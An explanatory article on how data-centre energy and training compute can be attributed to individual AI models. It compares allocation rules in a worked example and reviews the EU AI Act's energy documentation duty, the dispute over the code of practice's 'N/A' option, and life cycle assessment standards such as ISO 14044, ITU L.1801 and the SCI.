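# Attributing compute and energy to individual AI models for governance reporting

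## Why one data centre's energy can be divided among models in several ways

Attributing compute and energy to an AI model means working out how much of a data centre's activity belongs to that model. A data centre is a building full of servers, and the servers that run AI contain graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Energy is the electricity that the equipment and the building consume, measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh) or megawatt-hours (MWh, a thousand kWh). Compute is the amount of arithmetic the chips perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as one multiplication. Training compute is the FLOP used to make a model.

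The European Union's AI Act has rules on both energy and compute. Developers of general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots) must keep technical documentation, which under *Annex XI* includes the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". The Act uses compute to identify the most powerful models. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, consolidated in July 2026, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP.

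Annex XI does not explain how to split the electricity of a machine that several models shared. The Commission has since asked companies how to measure energy in both training and use, aiming for a common EU framework, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The difficulty is partly a lack of data, but even someone with perfect data would have to choose a rule for dividing the electricity among the models.

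### How models use machines

A model uses hardware in two phases, training and serving. During training, the developer's software passes large amounts of data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers after each pass. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. During serving, the finished model answers users' requests.

Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, simulated data centre power at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies and had to model training and serving differently. Training can be modelled as a list of jobs, each using a certain number of machines for a certain time. In serving, copies of each model instead stay on their machines, ready for prompts. The simulation adds copies as requests arrive faster, because each copy can handle only so many before its replies slow down.

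Baseline energy, which many papers call "idle" or "static" energy, is what a machine uses just by being switched on, whether or not it is working. Dynamic energy is the additional energy it uses when it works. *Energy Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how the energy of computing tasks adds up, attributes a GPU's baseline to leakage current, memory refresh and the clock signal, among other things. Nvidia's A100 draws 40–60 watts when idle and 300–400 watts at full load, so a GPU working at a tenth of its capacity draws well over a tenth of its peak power.

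The size of the baseline depends on the machine. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports that a server with eight H100s drew 1.8 kW when idle and 8.4 kW under a stress test, so its baseline was about 21% of its maximum. For two ordinary servers without GPUs, *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing* (2026) reports baselines of 54% and 66%. The higher this share, the more a model's figure depends on how the baseline is divided among models.

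Idle capacity means machines that are on but running no work, which operators often hold in reserve for a surge in demand or for the next job. Every machine uses some baseline energy, even when busy. An idle machine uses only that baseline energy, and no model is running on it to which the energy can be assigned.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. Language-model training typically reaches 20–60%, according to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, mainly because chips wait for data from memory and for earlier steps to finish. Vercellino and colleagues instead use the word for the share of machines that have work on them, which can be 100% while every chip runs at a third of its peak speed.

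The last term is the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling, power distribution and other overhead use 0.2 kWh for every kWh used by the computing equipment. The split between computing and overhead is slightly imprecise. An eight-GPU Nvidia server contains twelve fan modules for cooling, and Newkirk and colleagues point out that a meter on the server counts these as computing equipment.

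### What a meter can and cannot show

A meter at the grid connection records the data centre's total consumption. According to *From Chips to Grids*, a 2026 study by the European think tank interface, servers take roughly 55–65% of a large AI cluster's power at peak. Storage, networking, cooling and power delivery take the rest. A meter on a single server measures that server's power but doesn't identify which program was running. Attributing the power to a model requires matching each reading with a record of which job was using which chip at that moment.

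In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) measured how a university cluster of 756 GPUs used energy. They took a reading from every GPU each second for 31 days and matched the readings to the records of the scheduler, the software that assigns machines to users. The GPUs consumed 74,491 kWh, and the researchers traced 93% of it to users' jobs. The other 7% went to GPUs that no job held or that had no program on them.

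Matching power use to jobs was easier in this case because the researchers could see both the power data and the job records, and the scheduler gave each job whole GPUs. Their total covers only the GPUs, not the processors, fans and network equipment around them. When two programs share a GPU, the matching fails at the last step because current tools cannot measure each program's utilisation separately, as the Joint Research Centre notes.

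Outsiders have much less data. Large cloud companies rarely publish their facilities' loads, which they treat as business secrets, and Vercellino and colleagues add that even smaller centres that rent space to many customers often have poor data on their own power use at the rack or server level. According to interface, European monitoring covers PUE and total electricity but not how intensively operators use their AI hardware.

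### One hall, two models, five answers

Suppose that all the records exist. In one month the computing equipment in a hall uses 1,000 MWh, of which 300 is baseline and 700 is dynamic. Model A occupies 50% of the machine-hours (a machine-hour is one machine switched on for one hour) and causes 450 MWh of the dynamic energy. Model B occupies 30% and causes 250 MWh. The remaining 20% of machine-hours are idle. The PUE is 1.2. The machines are identical and have the same baseline in every hour, so the 300 MWh of baseline energy splits into 150 for A's hours, 90 for B's and 60 for the idle hours.

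| Allocation rule | Model A (MWh) | Model B (MWh) | Unassigned (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic energy only | 450 | 250 | 300 |
| Dynamic energy plus the baseline of occupied hours | 600 | 340 | 60 |
| The same, with idle capacity shared by occupied hours | 637.5 | 362.5 | 0 |
| The same, with idle capacity charged to B | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Idle capacity shared by occupied hours, multiplied by PUE | 765 | 435 | 0 |

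Counting only dynamic energy assigns each model the energy its work added. *JouleShare* (2026), a method for dividing a GPU's energy among the requests it handles together, first subtracts the power the GPU draws at rest, because this does not depend on which requests run. It then compares ways of splitting the remainder, such as the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint cost. This approach is sound for comparing two requests on a machine that would be on anyway, but weak for reporting on a whole hall. If every developer used it, their figures would add up to 700 MWh, while the hall would be billed for 1,000 MWh.

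Adding the baseline energy that machines use during the hours each model occupies them brings A to 600 MWh and B to 340 MWh. The argument for this rule is that a model running on a machine keeps other models off it, so all the energy the machine uses in that hour should be assigned to that model. The rule still leaves 60 MWh unassigned to either model.

Full sharing splits the idle 60 MWh between A and B in the ratio of their occupied hours, 50 to 30, which adds 37.5 MWh to A and 22.5 MWh to B. The two totals then sum to the hall's meter reading, which an auditor would like. But A's developer could fairly object if the spare machines had nothing to do with A.

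If the operator kept 20% of the hall free so that B could absorb a rush of users, it seems reasonable to assign the whole 60 MWh to B, which gives 600 and 400 MWh. SCS's *Sustainability Monitoring Architecture*, a blueprint for cloud platforms, follows this logic. It divides baseline energy according to the capacity each customer has reserved, and dynamic energy according to what each customer's virtual machines (software-defined shares of a server) drew. B would then hold 50% of the hall's machine-hours (its own 30% plus the reserve) and be assigned half the baseline energy. Meters don't record reservations, so someone checking B's figure would need the contract or the operator's booking records.

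Multiplying by PUE extends the figures from the computing equipment's energy to the whole building's. The fully shared figures become 765 MWh for A and 435 MWh for B, which add up to the site's total of 1,200 MWh.

A's figure ranges from 450 to 765, a factor of 1.7, depending on the rule, even though the measurements are the same. The ratio between the two models varies less. A uses about 1.8 times as much as B under most of these rules, and 1.5 times as much if the reserve is assigned to B. The comparison can mislead when two developers use different rules. If A's developer reports dynamic energy only and B's developer reports the fully shared figure with PUE, the published numbers are 450 and 435, and the two models appear to use almost the same amount of energy.

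### Sharing by head or by activity

There are other ways to split a baseline. One formula in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used set of rules for carbon accounting, gives each virtual machine its own dynamic power plus an equal part of the server's baseline:

P(vm) = U(vm) × Size(vm) × P(dyn) + P(base) / n

U(vm) is how busy the virtual machine is, Size(vm) is its size, P(dyn) is the difference between the server's maximum and baseline power, P(base) is the baseline power, and n is the number of virtual machines on the server. With two models in the hall, an equal split gives each 150 MWh of baseline energy, which by coincidence again brings their totals to 600 and 400 MWh.

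*Idle Power Matters*, a blog post from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), applies such rules to a single server that draws 200 watts when idle and 8 more for each percentage point of processor use. When two clients each use 10% of the processor, the server draws 360 watts and each client is assigned 180. If one client leaves, the server draws 280 watts, all of which is assigned to the remaining client. That client's figure rises by more than half, although its own work has not changed.

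In the same example, a second client then uses 40%, which brings the server to 600 watts. If the total is divided in proportion to use, the light client gets 120 watts and the heavy one 480. If the baseline is split equally and each client is also assigned its own dynamic power, the figures are 180 and 420. CNCF prefers to divide the baseline equally or by the size of each client, and compares it to the fee that flat owners pay for the upkeep of their building whether or not they are at home. That seems right for clients that reserved their space. Every rule has to assign the full baseline to some client, so a model's figure partly depends on what else was running on the server.

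### The baseline is not fixed either

The hall example takes the 300 MWh baseline as given, but its size depends on which machine state counts as idle. *The Model Parking Tax* (Vadari, 2026) reports that H100 GPUs drew about 72 watts with no program loaded and about 122 watts with a program loaded but no work to do. The chip raises its clock speed when a program opens a session on it, and keeps it raised. The size of the model made no difference, and a real language model with seven billion parameters idled within 0.03 watts of a similar-sized block of empty memory.

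An H100 that holds a model for a 30-day month and receives no requests has caused about 36 kWh of dynamic energy if the baseline is the empty chip, but none if the baseline is the loaded chip. The same choice changes the hall's figures. If its machines behaved like these GPUs, the idle ones would account for about 39 MWh of the baseline instead of 60, and A's figure for occupied hours would rise from 600 to about 613 MWh. Vadari also found that one driver setting removes nearly all of the loaded chip's extra draw, so the energy attributed to a model can depend on how the operator configures the driver.

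How idle energy is counted matters much more for serving than for training. On the university cluster, Lei and colleagues found that GPUs with a program loaded but almost no activity used 6% of the energy of training jobs and 48% of the energy of serving jobs. The serving share is high because users' requests come in bursts and the model has to stay ready between them. These shares leave out periods when no program was on the GPU, and they count only pauses of at least five seconds. Across all long jobs, the share was 10.7% with that cut-off, 13.9% with a one-second cut-off and 8.0% with a ten-second cut-off.

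Energy use also depends on how the operator spreads work across GPUs. The same researchers replayed one record of real requests to the same model on eight GPUs, once with the work spread evenly and once with it packed onto fewer GPUs. Packing cut total GPU energy to 56% of its level under the even spread, but the slowest 5% of requests took at least 80% longer.

### Why idle capacity does not enter a FLOP count

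An idle chip performs no operations, so it adds nothing to a compute figure. One can see this in the formula that the European Commission (2025) offers developers in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average utilisation.

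If 1,000 GPUs with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an H100, train a model for 100 hours at 50% utilisation, they perform 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the GPUs then stay on for another 25 hours without work, the compute total is the same whether or not the developer counts the idle hours, because counting all 125 hours lowers average utilisation to 40%. But by Vadari's figures, the idle hours add about 1.8 MWh of energy use if no program is loaded on the GPUs and about 3 MWh if one stays loaded, and someone has to decide whether to attribute that energy to the model.

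Idle time can still cause a mistake. A developer who counts all 125 hours, including the idle time, but still uses the 50% figure gets 2.25 × 10^23, which is a quarter too high. This arithmetic error can be corrected, and it would fall within the 30% margin that the European Commission allows for estimates. The hall's five figures for model A, however, have no single correct value to be checked against.

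Energy use is also not always proportional to FLOP while the chips are working. A GPU's clock speed and power limit change how much energy a computation takes, as *Energy Calculus* notes, but not the number of operations. Utilisation matters too, because a run at 20% of peak speed needs three times as many machine-hours as one at 60% for the same FLOP, and so uses three times the baseline energy. Converting a FLOP count into an energy figure therefore requires knowing how the hardware ran.

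Compute figures have a different weakness because they depend on which work is counted. A model may have learned from text that another model generated, or may have started as a copy of an older model that took months to train. Counting the operations used to generate that text or train the older model can change the new model's total by far more than any idle machine could.

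## The EU AI Act's energy figure for each model

There are several defensible ways to divide the hall's electricity, each giving a different figure for model A, but the AI Act requires the provider, the company that places a model on the market, to document one. Article 53 requires providers to draw up the documentation described in Annex XI and keep it current. Providers that don't know a model's energy consumption may base the figure on the computing resources they used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guidance page from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator.

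*AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024) describes how negotiations diluted the environmental provisions in the European Parliament's June 2023 position, particularly those on the energy that models use in service. Irina Orssich, a Commission official responsible for AI policy, said that energy had come up in the negotiations but that "it was hardly possible to measure it" (Euronews, 2024).

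### Who may see the figure

Most of the practical detail is in a code of practice, voluntary guidelines that industry, civil society and academics drew up to help providers comply with the Act. Providers that sign the code commit to documenting every item in its *Model Documentation Form*, though they may use a different layout. The form has tick boxes showing who may receive each item. The energy items are ticked for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but not for downstream providers, which are companies that build products on top of the model.

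The provider keeps the figure on file and gives it to the AI Office only on request, and the request must state a legal basis and a purpose. National authorities must request it through the AI Office. Officials who receive the figure must keep it confidential. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, an online copy of this part of the code, shows that signatories are only "encouraged to consider" publishing what they document.

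Customers can't use the figures to choose between models because the figures aren't public. Ebert and colleagues object that this secrecy weakens public oversight and the market's response. That seems right, although publishing the figures would not be enough to make them comparable while providers can choose their own methods.

The duty also leaves out some developers. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risks of the most powerful models. The reasoning is that open models already disclose a lot, but Ebert and colleagues point out that the required disclosures (weights, architecture and information on use) do not include energy. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must record the computing resources they used but not the energy.

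If a company modifies someone else's model and becomes the provider of the new version, its commitments under the code cover only the modification. Ebert and colleagues cite a seven-billion-parameter version of the open model BLOOM, which took 51,686 kWh to train and another 7,571 kWh to fine-tune (train further for particular tasks). A provider that modified a model on that scale would document only the fine-tuning energy, about 7,600 kWh. The form has a separate line for the original model's name, so an official could ask the original provider for the training energy, unless the open-source exemption applies.

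### The energy fields

The form has one field for an amount of energy, which covers training. The provider enters the amount in megawatt-hours to at least two significant figures, so 100 MWh becomes 1.0 × 10^2. In the next field, the provider describes how it measured or estimated the amount, with a recommended length of 100 words.

The provider chooses the method. Article 53(5) allows the Commission to prescribe one through a delegated act, a supplementary rule that the Act empowers it to adopt. The form's instructions apply only "in the absence of" such an act, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December 2026.

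The form also does not define where training begins and ends. A provider could include or leave out trial runs, abandoned runs and the generation of synthetic training text, and an official would know what the figure covers only if the provider explained it in the method box.

A provider may enter "N/A" if it cannot estimate the energy because it lacks critical information from a compute or hardware supplier. It should then state what kind of information is missing.

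For inference (generating responses), the provider reports how many floating-point operations (FLOP) a task took, instead of energy. The provider picks the task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (word fragments), and names the hardware. The form's sample entry is 5.1 × 10^17 FLOP. Neighbouring fields cover training time and training compute.

### Which of the hall's figures would fit

Suppose that model A did all its training in the hall during the month in the example, while model B answered users' requests. A's developer could fill in the training field in any of these ways:

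| What A's developer counts | Entry (MWh) |
|---|---|
| Dynamic energy only | 4.5 × 10^2 |
| Dynamic energy plus the baseline of occupied hours | 6.0 × 10^2 |
| The same, plus a share of idle capacity | 6.4 × 10^2 |
| The same, multiplied by PUE | 7.7 × 10^2 |
| Nothing, because the hall's owner withheld critical data | N/A |

All four numbers meet the form's requirements. Rounding to two significant figures changes an entry by at most 5%, whereas the choice of rule can raise A's figure by 70%. A full description of the method would reveal the rule, but a provider could easily use its hundred words to explain how it measured the chips' power and never mention idle machines.

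The form would not include any of the 250 to 435 MWh that the different rules assign to model B, because B used that energy to serve users.

An official could still roughly check the figure using hardware-days (the number of chips multiplied by the days they ran), which the AI Office can request. The form's sample entry includes 2 × 10^5 days on H100 GPUs, or 600,000 hours on eight-GPU servers. At the power Newkirk and colleagues measured, 1.8 kW when idle and 8.4 kW in a stress test, those servers would use between 1,080 and 5,040 MWh. Because the upper bound is nearly five times the lower one, an official could use this check to catch a misplaced decimal point but not to choose among A's four figures.

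### The dispute over "N/A"

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, objected to the exemption as soon as the code was final. *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July that he wanted the Commission to fix the problem when it assessed whether the code was adequate. The exemption stayed, and in October Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025), his complaint was that the exemption violates the Act's binding text and makes the transparency duty unenforceable.

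The text gives Lagodinsky a good argument. Annex XI covers providers that know their energy consumption and providers that have to estimate it, and it allows the second group to base the estimate on computing resources. It doesn't mention providers that can do neither, and it is hard to see who they would be. A company that rented enough chips to train a general-purpose model knows how many it rented and for how long, and it has to document its hardware-days anyway. Those figures and the chip's published power rating are enough for an estimate like the one above.

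The best defence of the exemption is probably that such an estimate could be wrong by a factor of several, so reporting it to two significant figures would overstate its precision. But the Act accepts estimates, and a provider can describe the uncertainty in the method box.

The exemption does reflect a real problem, because the provider has to report the energy but often does not own the meters. Ebert and colleagues note that the AI Act does not directly bind cloud firms and data centre operators. They assume that the leading developers have enough money or strategic value to get the data they need, and that smaller companies depend on whatever their cloud service offers. If so, "N/A" from one of the largest developers would deserve more suspicion than "N/A" from a start-up.

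Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 already offers a partial remedy by requiring data centre operators to tell each customer once a year how much energy is directly attributable to that customer. A customer that trained three models would still have to divide the total among them.

According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission told Lagodinsky that it could decide only whether the code as a whole was adequate. On that view, it could not amend the code to bring it into line with the Act, as Lagodinsky had suggested. Lagodinsky had also proposed that the Commission approve the code through an implementing act, which would give it "general validity" across the EU. Approving the present wording that way would extend the exemption to every provider, so the proposal helps only if the wording changes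 first.

The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, 2026). She asked the Commission to address the energy concerns themselves, to explain why it could not assess individual elements of the code, and to say how it would decide on an implementing act. She also requested a first meeting by 20 March.

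The inquiry is now closed. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), published on 8 October, announced the outcome. The Ombudsman's decisions do not bind the Commission, so its encouragement does not change the form.

Lagodinsky may be right about the exemption even if the Commission is right about its powers. The duty to document energy comes from Article 53, which a voluntary code cannot repeal. In practice, however, a provider that follows a code the Commission has judged adequate can reasonably expect the AI Office to accept "N/A".

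### Whether the duty covers inference

The phrase "energy consumption of the model" appears in a list of information about how the provider developed the model, though the phrase doesn't mention training. Ebert and colleagues read it as covering only development, which they regard as a significant gap. But MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the duty as covering both training and operations.

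The gap matters because inference can soon use more energy than training did. Ebert and colleagues cite measurements on the BLOOM models, for which 200 to 500 million inferences used as much energy as the initial training. At 100 million requests a day, such a model would reach that point in two to five days.

Ebert and colleagues base their legal argument for including inference on a different duty. Article 53 and Annex XII require providers to give downstream companies the technical information they need to build the model into their products. These provisions don't mention energy, but Ebert and colleagues argue that they could reasonably include the computing resources needed for inference, because a company has to know these to plan its own capacity. Providers would then disclose how much energy an inference typically uses. Deployers, the companies that use AI systems professionally,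 would report how many inferences they ran each month, and multiplying the two would give the total monthly energy use for inference.

The first part of this is plausible, since a buyer needs to know how much hardware a model requires. Inferring energy from computing resources takes a further step that the text doesn't spell out. The last part goes beyond interpretation, because the Act does not require deployers to report how many inferences they run, and Ebert and colleagues say only that the law should require it.

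The code, finished the following year, adopted a little of this. It includes the benchmarked FLOP count for inference, but makes it available to the authorities and not to the downstream companies whose needs the argument was based on. The Green Software Foundation overstates what the form requires by listing "energy consumption during inference" among its fields.

A FLOP count is a poor substitute for energy here because two runs that use different amounts of energy can produce the same entry on the form. The form's sample task would occupy an H100 for about 510 seconds at its peak speed, or for 5,100 seconds at a tenth of that speed. On the server that Newkirk and colleagues measured, one GPU's share of the power is about 1.05 kW under stress and 0.225 kW when idle. The fast run would therefore use about 0.15 kWh, and the slow run would use at least 0.32 kWh, counting only idle power.

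The benchmark also leaves out the energy used while a model waits for requests, which was nearly half of the serving energy on the cluster that Lei and colleagues studied.

### Which meter to read

If the Commission prescribed a method, it would have to choose the level at which to measure energy. Ebert and colleagues compare several, including the whole data centre, all the servers that worked on the model, and the GPUs and other parts inside each server.

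A data centre reading is the most complete, since it includes cooling and other overhead. It gives a model's energy use directly only if the provider uses the whole building for that model. It also mixes the model's efficiency with the building's. The average PUE worldwide was 1.58 in 2023, so the reading for the same training run would be about a third higher in an average building than in one with a PUE of 1.2.

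Ebert and colleagues recommend the second option, which they call the cumulative server level. A power distribution unit attached to each server, or a larger one that feeds a whole rack, records how much electricity the equipment uses, and the provider adds up the readings for all the servers it used. The total depends closely on the size of the model, the amount of data and the quality of the software, because it excludes the building's overhead.

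Many operators could already do this. In a 2023 survey by Green Grid, an industry group, 66% of data centres could track power at least by rack, but only about a third could collect power and utilisation data for individual servers and match them to their equipment inventory. Ebert and colleagues assume that the centres where large developers train models can do so too, because energy is such a large cost there. If they are right, the largest developers have little need for the "N/A" option.

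In the hall example, readings from A's servers during the hours it occupied them add up to 600 MWh. This rules out the 450 MWh figure, which omits the baseline, and the 765 MWh figure, which includes the building's overhead. It doesn't settle who is responsible for the idle machines' energy. Ebert and colleagues require the readings to match the hardware the provider used, but a provider that had reserved spare servers for its training run could argue either way about whether it "used" them. A rule would have to specify whether reserved machines count.

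### The Commission's study and the possible label

The Commission's consultation on measuring AI's energy use was open by 10 April 2026 and closed on 15 May. It is part of a wider study the Commission has commissioned. According to Enlit, the survey tested whether a proposed method was appropriate and practical, and focused on whether the necessary data exist and who can get them. Digital Watch reported that the Commission consulted suppliers of components and services as well as developers and deployers. These suppliers include the kind of firm whose missing data would justify an "N/A".

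The AI Office promised an aggregate summary of the responses, without direct quotes. It does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

Technical standards could also fill the gap. Article 40 of the Act requires the Commission to request standards on reporting and documentation that improve AI systems' resource performance, and on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. The standards bodies had not delivered these when the Bundesnetzagentur wrote its guidance, which says the detailed documentation requirements therefore remain undefined. France's communications regulator, Arcep (2025), has suggested that the work could include a common framework for measuring AI systems' environmental impact.

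The study is also meant to support the design of an energy and emissions label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU* and the Commission's notice. But MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission lacks a legal basis for such a label under the AI Act. This is plausible, because Article 53 requires providers to keep documents for the authorities, who must treat them as confidential, whereas a label would give the public a rating. The Commission might need new legislation, or it could make the label voluntary.

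The Commission is further along with data centres. Operators of all but the smallest data centres already report their energy use every year under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive. The Commission has proposed a common rating scheme, and its consultation on minimum performance standards runs until 14 December, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Rating a data centre is simpler than rating a model because the operator can read the building's total from a meter. A label for models would first need a single allocation rule. Otherwise model A could get a better grade under a rule that assigns it 450 MWh than under one that assigns it 765 MWh, even though its training was the same.

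### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. So far it has mostly worked through what it calls technical compliance dialogues with companies. It expects these dialogues to intensify after August and plans to use its formal powers when they are not enough. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises questions and answers from the Office, including on the documentation of energy consumption.

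The procedure for formal cases was still in draft in October. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported that the Office would have five years to impose a fine, and that any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Signatories of the code must keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after a model's release, so an official who questions an energy entry late in those ten years should still be able to read the provider's explanation of its method.

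## Life cycle assessment rules and the Mistral Large 2 study

Under the AI Act, a provider can divide shared electricity however it likes, as long as it describes the method. Life cycle assessment (LCA), a standardised way of adding up a product's environmental impacts from raw materials to disposal, is stricter. Many factories and farms pose the same problem as the shared hall. A dairy makes butter and skimmed milk from the same delivery, so anyone calculating the butter's footprint has to decide how much of the cow's impact to assign to it. ISO 14044, published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2006, ranks the methods for deciding this.

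### ISO 14044's order of preference

Assessors should avoid allocating a shared process's impacts among its products if they can, either by subdivision or by system expansion. Subdivision means breaking the process into smaller ones that each serve one product, and collecting data on each. System expansion means widening the study to cover everything the process delivers. If neither works, assessors should divide the impacts by physical causation, based on how energy and material use would change if the quantity of each product changed. If that fails too, they can use another relation between the products, such as their prices.

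The shares also have to add up to the total for the shared process. A rule that counts only dynamic energy fails this requirement because it leaves out the baseline. When several procedures seem reasonable, the assessor has to test how much the result depends on the choice.

In the hall, A trained on 50% of the machine-hours, B served users on 30%, and 20% were idle. Subdivision assigns most of the energy to one model or the other. Each model has whole servers to itself, so meters and job records give 600 MWh for A's servers and 340 MWh for B's. The remaining 60 MWh for idle machines and 200 MWh of overhead serve no single model. If A and B ran on the same GPU, subdivision could not separate even their server energy, because there would be no separate process to meter.

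Assessors can always use system expansion, which reports one total for both products, here 1,200 MWh for training A and serving B. But that total doesn't give an official a figure for A alone. Some assessors go further and subtract the energy the other product would have used elsewhere. If serving B in another building would take 500 MWh, A gets the remaining 700 MWh. But if training A elsewhere would take 750 MWh, the same method gives B 450 MWh, and the two figures add up to 1,150 MWh instead of 1,200. Each figure then depends on the efficiency of a building that neither model used.

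Allocating by physical causation works well for cooling. Nearly all the electricity a server draws turns into heat, so a model that uses more power needs more cooling, and multiplying by PUE is a fair approximation. Idle machines are harder because the answer depends on how large and lasting a change in demand the assessor considers, which ISO 14044 doesn't specify. If B's users sent slightly fewer requests tomorrow, the idle machines would draw the same power, so B doesn't seem to cause that energy use. But if B's peak fell by half for a year, the operator would probably switch the spare machines off, which suggests that B causes all of it. The longer view seems better for an annual report, since operators plan capacity over months, but it requires knowing why the machines were there. If the operator had failed to rent them out, neither model caused their energy use.

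The remaining option is to allocate the idle energy by price. If B's developer pays 50% more per machine-hour than A's, B accounts for 47% of the hall's revenue but 37.5% of the occupied hours, and its share of the idle energy rises from 22.5 to 28 MWh. If A's developer got a discount next month, B's footprint would rise even though nothing in the hall had changed. A company that trains in its own data centre pays no hourly price, so it would have to invent one.

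The order still narrows the range considerably. A's figure for the whole building is 720 MWh if the spare machines were B's reserve, 765 MWh if the models share them by occupied hours, and 792 MWh if the machines were there to replace servers that failed during A's training. The highest figure is 10% above the lowest, whereas the unranked rules gave figures from 450 to 765 MWh.

### What the AI standards add

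The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, has adapted life cycle assessment (LCA) to AI in Recommendation L.1801. The February 2026 version, ITU's *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2026), is in force. ETSI, a European standards body, has a technically equivalent text, ES 204 135. In April 2026 it sent its members the final draft, ETSI's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), for a vote.

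Both require assessors to allocate the "full life cycle impact of the infrastructure" to its users "according to their usage". ETSI lets the assessor choose how to measure usage, recommending only that allocations "should be suitable, e.g. energy or time-based allocation".

The choice between allocating by time and by dynamic energy hardly matters in the hall, where A's share is 625 MWh by time and 643 MWh by dynamic energy. It matters more when a model spends most of its time waiting for users. If B had caused only 100 MWh of dynamic energy, the hall's computing equipment would have used 850 MWh, and B's share would be 319 MWh by time but 155 MWh by dynamic energy. The rule also doesn't settle whether holding a machine in reserve counts as using it.

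Anyone comparing two AI systems must use equivalent allocation procedures for both and report any differences. This requirement would help readers a lot because a developer that followed it could not compare one system's dynamic energy with a total for the other that includes shared energy without disclosing the difference.

The Green Software Foundation, an industry group whose steering members include Google and Microsoft, is clearer about reserves. Its Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) is a rate:

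SCI = (E × I + M) / R

E is energy, I is the local grid's emissions per kWh, M is the embodied emissions (those from making and disposing of the hardware), and R is the functional unit, the quantity of service the footprint refers to, such as one request. Under the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*, E should include "all energy consumed by hardware reserved or provisioned", whether or not the software used it. B's E would therefore include the 60 MWh if its developer had reserved the spare machines. If nobody had reserved them, the assessor would have to decide whether they count as supporting infrastructure. The specification lists idle machines as a possible example of that category.

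The table shows how the hall's 1,000 MWh of computing energy would divide under these rules.

| Rule | Model A (MWh) | Model B (MWh) | Unassigned (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14044, subdivision only | 600 | 340 | 60 |
| L.1801 and ES 204 135, by time | 625 | 375 | 0 |
| L.1801 and ES 204 135, by dynamic energy | 643 | 357 | 0 |
| SCI, if B reserved the spare machines | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| SCI, if nobody reserved them | 600 | 340 | 60 |

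Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, proposes a stricter rule for companies that rent AI hardware by the hour. The rule counts each contracted hour at the power the chip draws while serving, even if the customer never used that hour. Under this rule, B's reserve would add 227 MWh instead of 60, and the two models' figures would total 1,167 MWh in a hall that used 1,000. Llopis-Garcia calls this the conservative choice and accepts that customers' figures may not add up to the provider's total. The rule is defensible for a customer that can't see the meters, but it violates ISO 14044's requirement that allocated shares add up to the total.

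The Green Software Foundation extended the SCI to AI in late 2025. According to its *SCI for AI Specification Ratified*, providers should disclose a provider score, which covers developing, training and deploying the model, and a consumer score, which covers inference and monitoring. Months earlier, the foundation's *SCI for AI Assembly Report* (2025) had listed two open allocation questions, which were how to divide a shared cluster and how to assign past training to current use. Having two scores removes the need to answer the second question, because the figure for a response never includes training emissions.

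Because of this split, a customer who looks only at the consumer score learns nothing about training. The provider score can use emissions per FLOP, per training token or per parameter, according to the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026). If a developer trains the same model for twice as long on twice as much data, its emissions and its score per parameter double, but its scores per FLOP and per token stay the same.

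The scores are also self-reported, with no requirement for independent verification. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Bootcamp* describes one organisation in the foundation's first training programme for users that couldn't measure its software's energy use because someone else owned the hardware. The organisation knew how much data moved through the system, but it wasn't clear who was responsible for supplying the power data. The same gap allows "N/A" on the EU form.

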